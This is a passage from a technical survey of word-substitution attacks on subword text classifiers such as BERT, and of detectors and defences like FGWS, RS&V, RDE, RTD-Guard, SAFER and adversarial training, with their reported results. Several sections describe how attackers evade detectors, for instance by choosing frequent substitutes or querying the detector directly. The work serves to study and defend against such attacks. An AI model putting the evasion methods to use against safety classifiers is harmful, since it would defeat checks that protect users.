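In the TokSuite measurements, mBERT's tokenizer splits 10% of English words. At that rate, a 200-word review has about 20 split words before anyone attacks it. If words split independently, that number would typically vary by about four between reviews.

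Suppose an attack replaces eight words in a 200-word review, or 4%, and the tokenizer splits half of the substitutes but only a tenth of the original words. The attack adds about three split words, which is less than the ordinary variation between reviews. An attack that replaces 13% of the words adds about ten, which would stand out. Counting pieces might therefore catch an attack that replaces many words in a long text but miss one that replaces few. Real reviews also vary more than this calculation assumes, because some contain many names, which often split.

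*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten detectors, but none of them counts subword pieces, so there is no measured detection rate to compare with this estimate.

The signal should be stronger for misspellings, since Liu and colleagues observed that they usually split into more pieces than the correct spellings. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, reports that paraphrasing such text lowered its log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a language model finds it, from −1.83 to −4.20. Replacing letters with lookalikes, such as "a" with the Greek α, lowered it to −5.71, which the paper attributes to the meaningless fragments that the tokenizer then produces.

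Even so, a language model's score doesn't always reveal misspellings. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, used GPT-2's perplexity to look for character-level attacks. On IMDB reviews, the AUROC was 55.0% for attacks on BERT and 64.0% for attacks on RoBERTa, where guessing gives 50%. On news items, it was 71.3% for both models. Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so a few misspellings probably change it little in a long review.

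Splitting a rare word into subwords can also hide it from a perplexity score, because perplexity averages over tokens. A text of 20 tokens, each with a log-probability of −3, has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. Suppose a rare synonym with a probability of 0.00009, or a log-probability of about −9.3, replaces one word.

| Text | Tokens | Total log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | −60.0 | 20.1 |
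| Rare synonym as one token | 20 | −66.3 | 27.5 |
| Rare synonym as four tokens | 23 | −66.3 | 17.9 |

The last two texts are equally improbable, but the one with more pieces has a lower perplexity than both the other and the original. This is because the first piece of a rare word may be hard to predict, while the rest are often easy. The numbers are invented, but the effect could occur with any language model that reads subwords. A detector can avoid it by summing the log-probabilities of each word's pieces and then averaging over words.

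### False alarms on names and technical terms

Legitimate text also contains rare words, such as names and technical terms, and FGWS cannot distinguish them from an attacker's substitutes. Mozes and colleagues give the example of an unaltered sentence about a film that resembles a "tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno". RoBERTa correctly rated it negative. FGWS then changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music". The probability of "negative" fell from 83.6% to 34.3%, so FGWS wrongly flagged the sentence as an attack.

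The rarest word in the sentence was probably "interspliced", which has a log frequency of 0 in the training texts. FGWS left it alone, presumably because it found no more common replacement in WordNet or the GloVe vectors. A detector that depends on a dictionary of whole words therefore has the same gap as an attack that depends on one.

In a favourable review of a concert DVD, FGWS changed "munich" to "germany", "playback" to "editing" and "tumble driers" to "fall dryer". Those changes look harmless to the rating. But FGWS also changed "wholeheartedly recommend" to "disagree recommend", and this poor replacement for an ordinary word moved RoBERTa's prediction from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative.

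Many bad replacements do no damage, because the classifier wasn't relying on those words. Applying FGWS to all unaltered test texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2. FGWS's final check on the classifier's confidence therefore prevents many false alarms that a simple list of rare words would raise. A detector based on piece counts would need a similar check, or a surname like "lindqvist" would trigger it every time. The problem is likely to be worse when names help predict the label, as they do in news classification.

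### Random substitution and vote

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) tests for fragile combinations of words instead of rare words. Unlike an ordinary text, an attacked text contains a combination of words chosen to fool the classifier together, so changing some of them at random should often break the combination.

They first tested the idea by replacing words with the unknown token. With 40% of the words replaced, a convolutional network still classified more than 90% of ordinary news items correctly, and it recovered the right label for about half the items TextFooler had altered. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better because synonyms keep more of the meaning.

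The detector, RS&V, works as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the text.
2. In each copy, replace a random 60% of the words with random synonyms (80% for IMDB reviews), leaving the most frequent words alone. The synonyms come from WordNet and counter-fitted GloVe vectors.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and add up the raw scores for each class.
4. Flag the text if the class with the highest total differs from the label of the original input.

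The copies can read quite badly. In one news item about web browsers, "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk". The classifier wrongly labeled the attacked item "world news", but its combined prediction from the copies was "science and technology", with 93.6% probability.

| F1 against PWWS | DISP | FGWS | RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, BERT | 70.3% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| News, RoBERTa | 65.3% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
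| IMDB, BERT | 72.2% | 88.2% | 95.4% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 70.0% | 89.1% | 94.7% |

In this comparison, FGWS has an F1 score of 89.1% on the same task where the original paper reported 82.3%, so F1 scores from different papers are not directly comparable. RS&V scores highest on all four tasks, but it runs the classifier about 26 times per text, while FGWS runs it twice.

RS&V doesn't need word counts to decide which words look suspicious, so it works the same way with any tokenizer. It does need entries in a dictionary of synonyms. If an attacker inserts a misspelling or a newly formed word, RS&V can only replace the words around it. (The vote also supplies a corrected label, which makes the method a defence as well as a detector.)

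### The model's own vectors

A subword classifier combines the pieces of a text into a vector, and an attacked text may have an unusual vector. Yoo and colleagues detect attacks by looking for such vectors, which requires no dictionary, frequency list or attacked examples.

They take up to 8,000 of the classifier's training texts and record the vector that the final layer produces for each. A method called kernel PCA reduces the 768 numbers in each vector to the 100 combinations that vary most. For each class, they then fit a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, with a centre μ and a matrix Σ that describes how far the vectors spread in each direction. When a new text arrives, the detector takes its reduced vector z and computes its squared distance from the centre of the class that the classifier chose:

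D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose the vectors of a class are two-dimensional, with a standard deviation of 3 units horizontally and 1 unit vertically. A text 3 units to the right of the centre has D² = 1, while one 3 units above it has D² = 9 and is much more suspicious. A larger distance means a lower probability density, although Σ also affects the density.

A few outliers among the training texts can inflate Σ so much that attacked texts look normal. The researchers therefore estimate μ and Σ from the most tightly clustered subset of the texts. They call the full method robust density estimation (RDE), and fitting it takes about 25 seconds.

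The table shows the share of attacked texts that three detectors caught when each wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. The strict version of TextFooler uses the higher similarity minimums that Morris and colleagues proposed.

| Attack on BERT | GPT-2 perplexity | FGWS | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 48.7% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 37.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| IMDB, BAE | 27.0% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
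| IMDB, strict TextFooler | 24.5% | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 31.7% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 29.2% | 79.9% | 54.3% |
| SST-2, BAE | 22.2% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

FGWS does best against PWWS, whose WordNet synonyms are often rare. It does much worse against BAE, whose masked language model tends to propose words that are common in that context. RDE's performance doesn't vary with the attack in this way, but it catches only about half to two-thirds of the attacks on SST-2. Yoo and colleagues suggest this is because SST-2's sentences are short.

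RDE also detected the character-level attacks that perplexity mostly missed, with an AUC of 91.0% for BERT and 92.9% for RoBERTa on IMDB. The pieces the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into apparently make the classifier's final vector unusual, although the wrong label could also have this effect.

These tests used roughly equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts. When only about one text in ten was attacked, RDE's F1 against strict TextFooler on IMDB fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, although its detection rate hardly changed. The tests also left out failed attacks. Including them lowered the AUC sharply for BAE and strict TextFooler, partly because some failed attacks are almost identical to the original text.

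*Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (Biju, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) examines which parts of BERT the label for a text depends on. The smaller BERT has 144 attention heads, the components through which one token's vector influences another's. For each text, the method finds a small set of heads, usually 20 to 40, that gives the same label as the full model. In the middle layers, it then turns the active heads off and the inactive ones on, and records whether the label stays the same.

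A small network learns to recognise attacks from these results. Biju and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.45% across ten tasks, compared with the best earlier detector for each task. Their attacks include deletions, antonyms and character changes, so the figure doesn't measure performance on synonym substitution alone.

### A detector that reads pieces

RTD-Guard, a detector published by Zhu and colleagues in 2026, uses the 2020 language model ELECTRA. During ELECTRA's training, another model replaced some of the tokens in each text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learned to pick out the replacements. A synonym attack also replaces words with plausible alternatives, so ELECTRA may recognise these substitutions without further training.

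RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA to score every token and masks the five most suspicious ones. It runs the classifier on the text before and after masking, and flags the text if the probability of the original answer changes by more than 30 percentage points (a squared change above 0.09).

In one news item, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's answer moved from science and technology to world news, which it gave a 54% probability. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and the first part of "leiter", leaving the piece "ter". It also masked an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the item. BERT then chose science and technology with 96% probability. The probability of world news therefore fell by at least 50 percentage points, a squared change of at least 0.25.

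The tokenizer affects how many words the five masks can cover, because RTD-Guard masks tokens rather than words. In another item, an attack had changed "Victoria" to "Clockwork" and "adopts" to "enact". "Clockwork" used two masks and "enact" used one. The other two went to a stray "#" and ";" from a badly converted apostrophe. An attack that inserts several words that split into many tokens could use up the masks before the detector reaches every inserted word, though masking one token may be enough to disrupt a word's effect.

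| Attack on BERT | FGWS | RDE | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, PWWS | 91.0% | 89.7% | 98.1% |
| News, BAE | 65.0% | 89.6% | 98.1% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 88.2% | 88.2% | 98.1% |
| IMDB, BAE | 62.1% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 88.9% | 83.8% | 97.6% |
| Yelp, BAE | 62.4% | 90.4% | 98.9% |

These detection rates were measured with false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts. The advantage over RDE may be smaller than it looks, because RDE detected 92.7% of Yelp reviews attacked by PWWS in the original tests by Yoo and colleagues, but 83.8% in this comparison. The comparison also leaves out SST-2, where the earlier detectors performed worst.

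RTD-Guard handles names better than FGWS in principle. Zhu and colleagues found that the tokens ELECTRA scores as least natural in ordinary texts are typically proper nouns, rare entities and connecting words. Masking them usually changes the classifier's output very little, so they seldom cause a false alarm. By contrast, a detector that uses gradients to find the most influential words often masks the adjectives that make a review positive. When the researchers allowed more masks per text, the gradient-based detector raised many more false alarms, while RTD-Guard's results stayed stable or improved.

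### Attackers who avoid rare words

FGWS is weak against attackers who choose common substitutes, and one attack did so by accident. In an unfavourable review of a horror film, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", and RoBERTa's prediction changed to positive. "Ancient" is about 20 times rarer than "old" in the training reviews (log frequencies of 5.06 and 8.03), but it still occurs about 158 times. That was evidently too often for the detector's threshold, and FGWS changed nothing.

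Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words. They report, without figures, that this substantially weakened the attacks because it left fewer candidates. But an attacker doesn't need to match frequencies to evade FGWS. A substitute can be much rarer than the original, as "ancient" is, as long as its frequency stays above the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by letting the attacks query the classifier and its detector together. An attack then keeps only substitutions that work with the detector in place. The table shows a convolutional network's accuracy on attacked news items after the detector has corrected the labels it flags as wrong.

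| Attack | No detector | FGWS, attacker unaware | FGWS, attacker aware | RS&V, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 84.8% |

FGWS loses most of its benefit once the attacker can account for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks switched to frequent words. RS&V lost very little, probably because its random copies give a slightly different answer each time, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a substitution helped. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might do better.

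The network in this test reads whole words, so the result may not carry over exactly to BERT. If it does, counting subword pieces would also be a less reliable way to detect attacks. Tokenizers keep most common words whole, so an attack that sticks to frequent substitutes would hardly change the number of pieces. Such an attack would also help test how much attacks depend on fragmentation, since split words could explain little of its success.

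To try to evade RDE, Yoo and colleagues let attacks continue after the label had flipped, until the classifier gave the wrong label at least 90% probability. They aimed to move the text's vector well inside the wrong class, where it would look normal.

| Attack on RoBERTa, IMDB (AUC) | FGWS, ordinary | FGWS, continued | RDE, ordinary | RDE, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 88.0% | 90.5% | 98.6% | 92.9% |
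| PWWS | 93.6% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 92.0% |

The continued attacks were harder for RDE to detect but easier for FGWS, because they changed more words. For TextFooler, they also raised the number of queries per text from 625 to 786. Running both detectors would therefore make evasion harder, since common words help an attacker evade FGWS and additional substitutions help against RDE.

An attacker with a full copy of the model can also search for substitutions that raise the density score itself. Yoo and colleagues found that such attacks get past RDE, but the resulting texts contain more grammatical errors and preserve less of the original meaning. The published results for RTD-Guard include no comparable test, because all four attacks were designed without regard to the detector.

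## Which defences still work when the model reads subwords?

A detector flags a suspicious text, while a defence tries to make the classifier label it correctly. Defences that change the text before the tokenizer splits it work the same way with any tokenizer. Others calculate how far a word's vector could move if an attacker replaced the word. This assumes one vector per word, but BERT's tokenizer often splits a word into several tokens.

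### One code for each group of synonyms

Synonym encoding, a defence from 2021, groups synonyms and gives every word in a group the same representation. Suppose a defender groups "comic", "funny", "comical" and "risible", and replaces each with "funny" before the tokenizer runs. The classifier then receives the single token `funny` whichever of the four words the attacker picks, so the number of subwords in "risible" no longer matters.

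The classifier also can no longer distinguish a comic film from a risible one. Hauser and colleagues comment that the method works well but limits what the network can express. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports the method's results for a convolutional network on IMDB reviews. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 87.6%, about two points below the undefended network's, while accuracy under PWWS was 62.2%, compared with 0.6% for the undefended network.

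The remaining losses probably come from the borders between groups. "Funny" is close in meaning to both "comic" and "odd", but a defender who puts all three in one group makes "comic" and "odd" identical to the classifier. If "odd" goes into another group, an attacker can still replace "funny" with it.

### How SAFER proves that an attack will fail

SAFER, the defence by Ye and colleagues, replaces each word x in a text X with a random member of its perturbation set P(x), which contains up to 100 related words. The vote share g(X, c) is the probability that the classifier f gives class c to a random version of X. The defended classifier returns the class with the largest vote share.

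The proof compares the random versions of the original text with those of an attacked text. Suppose the attacker replaces x with a synonym x′, and the two words' perturbation sets are equally large but only partly the same. The overlap in the worst case is

q(x) = smallest value of |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)| over all allowed synonyms x′

SAFER replaces each word independently, so the two texts have at least a share q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … of their random versions in common. The versions they share are equally likely under both texts, so they add the same amount to each vote. Only the rest can differ, which gives a limit on how far any vote share can move:

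|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X, where q_X = 1 − q(x₁) × q(x₂) × …

In the worst case, the correct class loses q_X and its closest rival gains q_X. No allowed substitution can change the label if

g(X, correct class) − g(X, closest rival) − 2q_X > 0

If the two-word text "comic heist" has overlaps of 0.95 for "comic" and 0.98 for "heist", their product is 0.931, so q_X is 0.069. If the original vote is 90% to 10%, an attacker can shift it to 83.1% against 16.9% at worst, so the label doesn't change.

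Long reviews would be much harder to protect if every replaceable word reduced the product. With 50 such words that each have an overlap of 0.98, the product would fall to 0.36, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't be enough. SAFER builds its perturbation sets by linking each word to its synonyms, those to their synonyms, and so on. If the linked group has no more than 100 words, every member gets the entire group as its perturbation set, so the overlap is exactly 1. Swapping one member for another changes nothing, much as in synonym encoding. Only words from larger groups reduce the product.

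SAFER can't run every random version, so it estimates the votes from 5,000 samples and subtracts an allowance for chance. With n samples, C classes and a permitted error probability δ, the allowance is

2 × √[(ln(1/δ) + ln C) / 2n]

For two classes and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 0.046, so SAFER gives a guarantee only if the estimated margin is above nearly five percentage points.

### What the guarantee covers

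Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. On IMDB, Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 87.35% for BERT, 82.03% for a character-level network and 81.16% for a word-level one. The proof doesn't refer to tokens because the classifier f includes its tokenizer, so it holds whether a random replacement has one piece or four.

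The limit of 100 words per set is a compromise, as tests with the whole-word network show.

| Largest perturbation set | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 words | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sets contain more groups in full, so the gap between the two columns shrinks from 23 points to 2. But using them also replaces words with more distant ones, which damages ordinary reviews. Certification was much harder on Amazon reviews with five classes, where the whole-word network reached only 24.92%.

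The guarantee covers only substitutes in the defender's own synonym table. Ye and colleagues counted two words as synonyms if their counter-fitted vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler, in the version that Hauser and colleagues tested, accepts anything above 0.5, so many of its substitutes fall outside the table, as do misspellings such as "rewatchible". Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "out-of-vocabulary" token to every word's synonym set as a simple first step against such substitutes.

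Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, object that a defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses. RanMASK was the only defence with a mathematical guarantee in their review that didn't need the attacker's synonym list. It hides random parts of the text instead of replacing them with synonyms, then takes a vote among the classifier's predictions.

### Bounds on word vectors

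Interval bound propagation takes the vectors of a word and all its allowed substitutes and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest output that inputs within those limits could produce. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case within the output limits, no allowed substitution can change the label.

Suppose a whole-word classifier gives each word a single number.

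| Position | Words and their values | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | comic 0.4, funny 0.6, comical 0.3, risible −0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| 2 | heist 0.1, robbery −0.1, burglary 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

Suppose the score is 2 × (first value) + (second value) + 0.8, and the label is "positive" whenever the score is above zero. The lowest possible score is −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.3, so one calculation proves that all 12 possible texts keep the label. In a real network, the intervals also include combinations of coordinates that belong to no actual word. The intervals get looser with each layer, so the bound may fail to certify a text whose label no attack could change.

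A convex hull fits more tightly because it contains only the weighted averages of the actual word vectors, such as 70% "comic" and 30% "funny". Convex-hull defences, including ASCC and DNE, train the classifier to give the right label throughout the hull.

With the toy WordPiece vocabulary, the same substitutions no longer line up.

| Text | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
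| comic heist | comic | heist | | | |
| funny heist | funny | heist | | | |
| comical heist | comic | a | l | heist | |
| risible heist | r | i | s | ible | heist |

An interval for the second position would have to cover `heist`, `a` and `i`, even though the attacker didn't change the second word. The third position is sometimes empty. Ye and colleagues conclude that interval methods don't apply to models that read characters or subwords.

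A defender could still use interval or hull methods with BERT, but they need an extra rule to handle substitutes that split into a different number of pieces, and the protection depends on which rule is used. One rule would allow only substitutes with as many pieces as the original word, which would protect against "funny" but not "comical" or "risible". Another would average the pieces of each word into one vector, but the classifier would need training on these averages. A third would calculate separate bounds for every possible sequence length and arrangement, but the number of cases would multiply with each replaceable word.

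Size is a further problem. Hauser and colleagues note that interval methods don't yet scale to large models and datasets.

### The Growth Bound Matrix

Bouri and Saoud's defence limits how strongly each input number can affect each output number. Their Growth Bound Matrix M has an entry M_ij for every pair, at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j. If a substitution moves the inputs by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, output i can change by at most

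M_i1 × |δ₁| + M_i2 × |δ₂| + …

With entries of 2 and 1 and movements of 0.1 and 0.05, the output changes by at most 0.25. During training, the method adds the sum of all the entries to the usual error, so the network learns to classify well while keeping its slopes small.

Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for an LSTM, a convolutional network and S4, a newer design that, like the LSTM, reads text in sequence. The table gives accuracy on IMDB reviews for a bidirectional LSTM that reads whole words.

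| Defence | Ordinary reviews | PWWS | Genetic attack | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Synonym encoding | 86.8% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 84.3% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 75.5% |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

With interval bounds, accuracy barely depends on the attack, but it falls by more than 11 points on ordinary reviews. The Growth Bound Matrix causes no such drop here. Training the LSTM with it is also faster, taking 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

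Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% as certified accuracy, but the table shows it is the accuracy left after the particle swarm attack. PWWS reduced the same network's accuracy to 76.8%. A certified figure should hold against every attack the certificate covers, so 84.3% is better read as the result of one test. On S4, the defence left only 49.4% accuracy under PWWS and 42.6% under the particle swarm attack.

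Bouri and Saoud use BERT only as an embedding layer, which turns the text into vectors for an LSTM or convolutional network. The matrix limits how that network responds to the vectors, but not how far BERT's own 12 layers move them when "comic" is replaced by "risible", which BERT splits into r + i + s + ible. Bouri and Saoud also restrict the method to substitutions that keep the input length fixed, and a synonym that splits into more pieces than the original word breaks that condition inside BERT.

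### Tests on BERT

Bouri and Saoud also compare BERT-based classifiers under TextFooler on IMDB reviews.

| Defence | Ordinary reviews | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| SAFER | 93.5% | 9.5% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| RanMASK | 93.2% | 22.0% |
| Convex hull (DNE) | 90.4% | 28.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| Text-CRS | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 92.1% | 90.6% |

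SAFER's 9.5% against TextFooler is compatible with its certified accuracy of 87.35% on the same kind of reviews, because the certificate covers only substitutions in the defender's table, and TextFooler can use others. Text-CRS, which also makes random changes and takes a vote, did far better, so not all methods of this kind share the weakness.

The two convex-hull defences protect BERT much less than ASCC protected the LSTM. The mismatch between words and tokens may contribute, but the LSTM faced different attacks under different limits, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of subwords.

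FreeLB++ also works on vectors but doesn't need one per word. During training, it finds small shifts in the token vectors that most increase the classifier's error, and trains the classifier to give the right label despite them. It can shift the four vectors of "risible" as easily as the one vector of "comic", and it needs no synonym list. Li, Xu and colleagues adapted it from an earlier method, FreeLB, by searching further from the original vectors, which raised accuracy in this comparison from 29.0% to 45.3%. But the shifts never add or remove a token, so training doesn't prepare the classifier for the change in token count that a substitution can cause.

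The 90.6% for the Growth Bound Matrix comes from a test on 500 reviews, in which TextFooler flipped fewer than 2% of the correct answers. It is the best result in the table, but only this experiment supports it, because the mathematical bound does not cover BERT.

### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds attacked texts with their original labels to the training data. The tokenizer splits these texts as it would any others, so the classifier trains on "risible" in the same four pieces that it will receive during a real attack.

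In the BERT-Attack paper, this training raised accuracy under attack on the MNLI inference task from 7.9% to 23.1%. If accuracy without an attack stayed near 85%, the attack still flipped almost three-quarters of the correct answers. Li, Xu and colleagues tested BERT on AG News with limits on the attacker, which included trying at most 50 synonyms per word and changing no more than 30% of the words.

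| Attack on BERT, AG News | Attacked accuracy, ordinary training | With attacked texts added |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 19.1% | 38.6% |
| TextBugger | 23.5% | 43.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 27.2% | 42.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary news fell by only 0.1 points. TextFooler also needed more queries per text, 404 instead of 317.

Such gains aren't guaranteed. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on 103,026 news items altered by TextFooler, the attack's success rate fell from 84.99% to 56.20%. On Yelp, where they added more altered texts, the success rate rose from 90.47% to 95.12%. They suggest that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the altered versions make weak training material, since 26% differ from the original in only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Another possible reason is that many altered texts had lost their original meaning, so some of their labels no longer fit.

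Generating the attacked news texts and training on them took 45 hours, while ordinary training took 19 minutes. A version that generated new attacked texts throughout training took 160 hours and reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 34.54%.

### Random substitutes in training and a vote afterwards

Hauser and colleagues' own defence replaces the expensive attack with random substitution. For each batch of training texts, it works as follows:

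1. Use gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most, leaving out stop words.
2. List every word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity to the original above a chosen minimum.
3. Pick a substitute at random, with a probability proportional to 1 − cosine similarity.
4. Train on the altered batch together with the original one.

The third step selects distant candidates more often because attacks do too. A candidate with a similarity of 0.6 is four times as likely to enter the text as one with a similarity of 0.9.

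Random substitution trains the classifier on words that would otherwise rarely appear in its training data. The median word that TextFooler removed from news items occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. On Yelp, the figures were 4,240 and 19. If the tokenizer splits such a rare word, random substitution also puts the word's usual pieces in many more training texts.

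When the trained classifier receives a text, the defence makes eight copies, replaces a random 40% of the words in each (again skipping stop words) and adds up the classifier's raw scores for the copies. The table shows attack success rates, with a minimum word similarity of 0.5 for all three attacks.

| Texts and attack | Ordinary BERT | Random substitutes in training | Training and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
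| AG News, TextFooler | 84.99% | 52.37% | 3.93% |
| AG News, PWWS | 16.38% | 10.73% | 2.55% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 20.72% | 18.61% | 3.73% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 90.47% | 29.79% | 4.37% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 33.26% | 10.52% | 2.54% |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 49.53% | 16.49% | 4.86% |

All six final rates are below 5%, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point on each dataset. In a separate test, TextFooler without its sentence filter had a 5.04% success rate on Yelp. Voting works less well without the training. It still reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 10.32%, but accuracy on ordinary news dropped from 94.57% to 87.89%.

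Both steps edit whole words before tokenization, so the defence should work with any subword model. Its main assumption is that the attacker's limit on word similarity is at least as strict as the defender's. Hauser and colleagues say the method makes sense only under this condition, and they always set the two limits equal. PWWS and BERT-Attack normally have no such limit, and the low rates in the table don't cover those usual versions, which succeed far more often.

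The attacks also ran against the classifier without its vote, which was then used to correct the finished texts. A real attacker would query the complete system, which Hauser and colleagues expect to be harder to attack because its random answers make the important words harder to find. The RS&V detector, which also votes over random copies, held up well when attackers queried it directly, but that test used a whole-word network.

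### Training on varied cuts

Another approach changes how the tokenizer cuts words during training, but not the words themselves. BPE-dropout, introduced in 2020 for training translation models, does this by randomly skipping merges. A word may appear whole in one pass through the data and in pieces in the next, always with the same correct answer. After training, the tokenizer returns to its standard cuts.

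MaxMatch-Dropout does the same for WordPiece, which has no merges to skip when it splits a word. It randomly drops matching vocabulary entries, so the tokenizer takes a shorter piece. With the toy vocabulary, WordPiece normally splits "reviewable" into review + able. If `review` is dropped, it produces re + view + able.

BPE-dropout gives little control over how much the text changes. Steger and colleagues applied it 50,000 times to one sentence. At a skipping probability of 0.25, it made an average of three extra splits. At 0.5, it made an average of 22, ranging from 6 to 44 per sample. It also produces some splits far more often than others.

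Their study therefore compares methods that set the number of splits directly:

- StochasTok, an existing method, picks a random token and replaces it with two shorter vocabulary entries, then repeats this until it has made the required number of splits.
- StochasTok-Uni first decides how many times to split each token, then chooses with equal probability among all cuts with that many splits.
- Uniform-K chooses with equal probability among all cuts of the whole text at a set distance from the canonical one. Its pieces may cross the old token boundaries.
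- Uniform chooses among all possible cuts of the text, which usually means many more splits.

StochasTok can't produce every cut, because each step must split a token into two vocabulary entries. In the toy vocabulary with "revolution", no two entries join to make the whole word, so StochasTok could never split it, although the vocabulary allows eight non-canonical cuts. StochasTok-Uni and Uniform-K can produce them.

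### Random cuts and worst-case cuts

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on a language game made up of multiple-choice questions, such as which word contains the most of a given letter. They then tested it on the questions split into tokens at random. The table shows results for training with one extra split for every ten tokens.

| Cuts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical cuts | Change on random cuts |
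|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 94.8% | −8.8 points |
| Uniform-K | 93.8% | −4.8 points |

All three methods lost less than one point with five extra splits for every ten tokens. Accuracy on canonical segmentations stayed about the same, and the trained model takes no longer to run.

Searching for the worst cut does far more damage than choosing one at random. The search starts from the canonical cut and tries every cut that introduces two new tokens, for example by splitting one token in two or by moving the boundary between neighbours. It keeps the cut that most favours a wrong answer over the right one, then repeats from there. The search reduced the accuracy of the model trained only on canonical cuts from 94% to 6.1%. With Uniform-K training, accuracy fell only to 69.6%.

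The protection seems to come from the wider range of cuts, not from each cut appearing equally often. When Steger and colleagues limited StochasTok-Uni to the cuts StochasTok can reach, it was no more robust than StochasTok. A version of StochasTok that could also split a token directly into three did better against stronger searches.

Giving the model examples with varied tokenization helped even without training, though the benefit was small on ordinary question sets. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model received five solved examples before each question. When the question had a worst-case tokenization, accuracy was 18.8% with canonically tokenized examples and 50.4% with examples tokenized by StochasTok. On school science questions, random tokenization lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 71.3%, and ten examples tokenized by Uniform raised it to 75.2%.

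Splitting words in varied ways from the start of training raised a small model's perplexity on ordinary text from 29.8 to 53.1, because the model, which had 50 million parameters, also had to learn to predict unusual pieces. On text with five extra splits for every ten tokens, the same training lowered perplexity from 475 to 30.

### What the theory assumes

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a re-cut text can change the output of a transformer with one layer. They represent the text as a table with one column per token, where each column contains a single 1 that marks the token's place in the vocabulary. Replacing one token changes one column by a distance of √2, so k replacements change the whole table by at most √(2k). Multiplying by the size of the embedding table, ‖W‖, and by a constant C for the layers above gives

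change in output ≤ C × ‖W‖ × √(2k)

The limit doubles when four times as many tokens are changed. Its formula doesn't include the training method, which can affect the limit only through the weights it produces. To make that link, Steger and colleagues measured vectors inside the model and found that, after training on varied subword splits, different splits of the same common word produced more similar vectors.

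The proof compares the two tables column by column, so it works only if both texts have the same number of tokens. Dividing a word into different subwords usually changes that number. Splitting the first token in two adds a column and shifts all the later ones, the same mismatch that causes problems for interval bounds on BERT. The formula applies to a moved boundary, such as jui + cy becoming juic + y, but a split needs a further argument.

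### Different cuts are not different words

The attacks in this work keep every letter of the text and change only how it is split into tokens. Someone who can only submit text can't do this. A synonym attacker replaces the word, which also changes its meaning and frequency, so a model that has learned to read "comic" as c + o + m + i + c may still have learned little about a synonym such as "risible".

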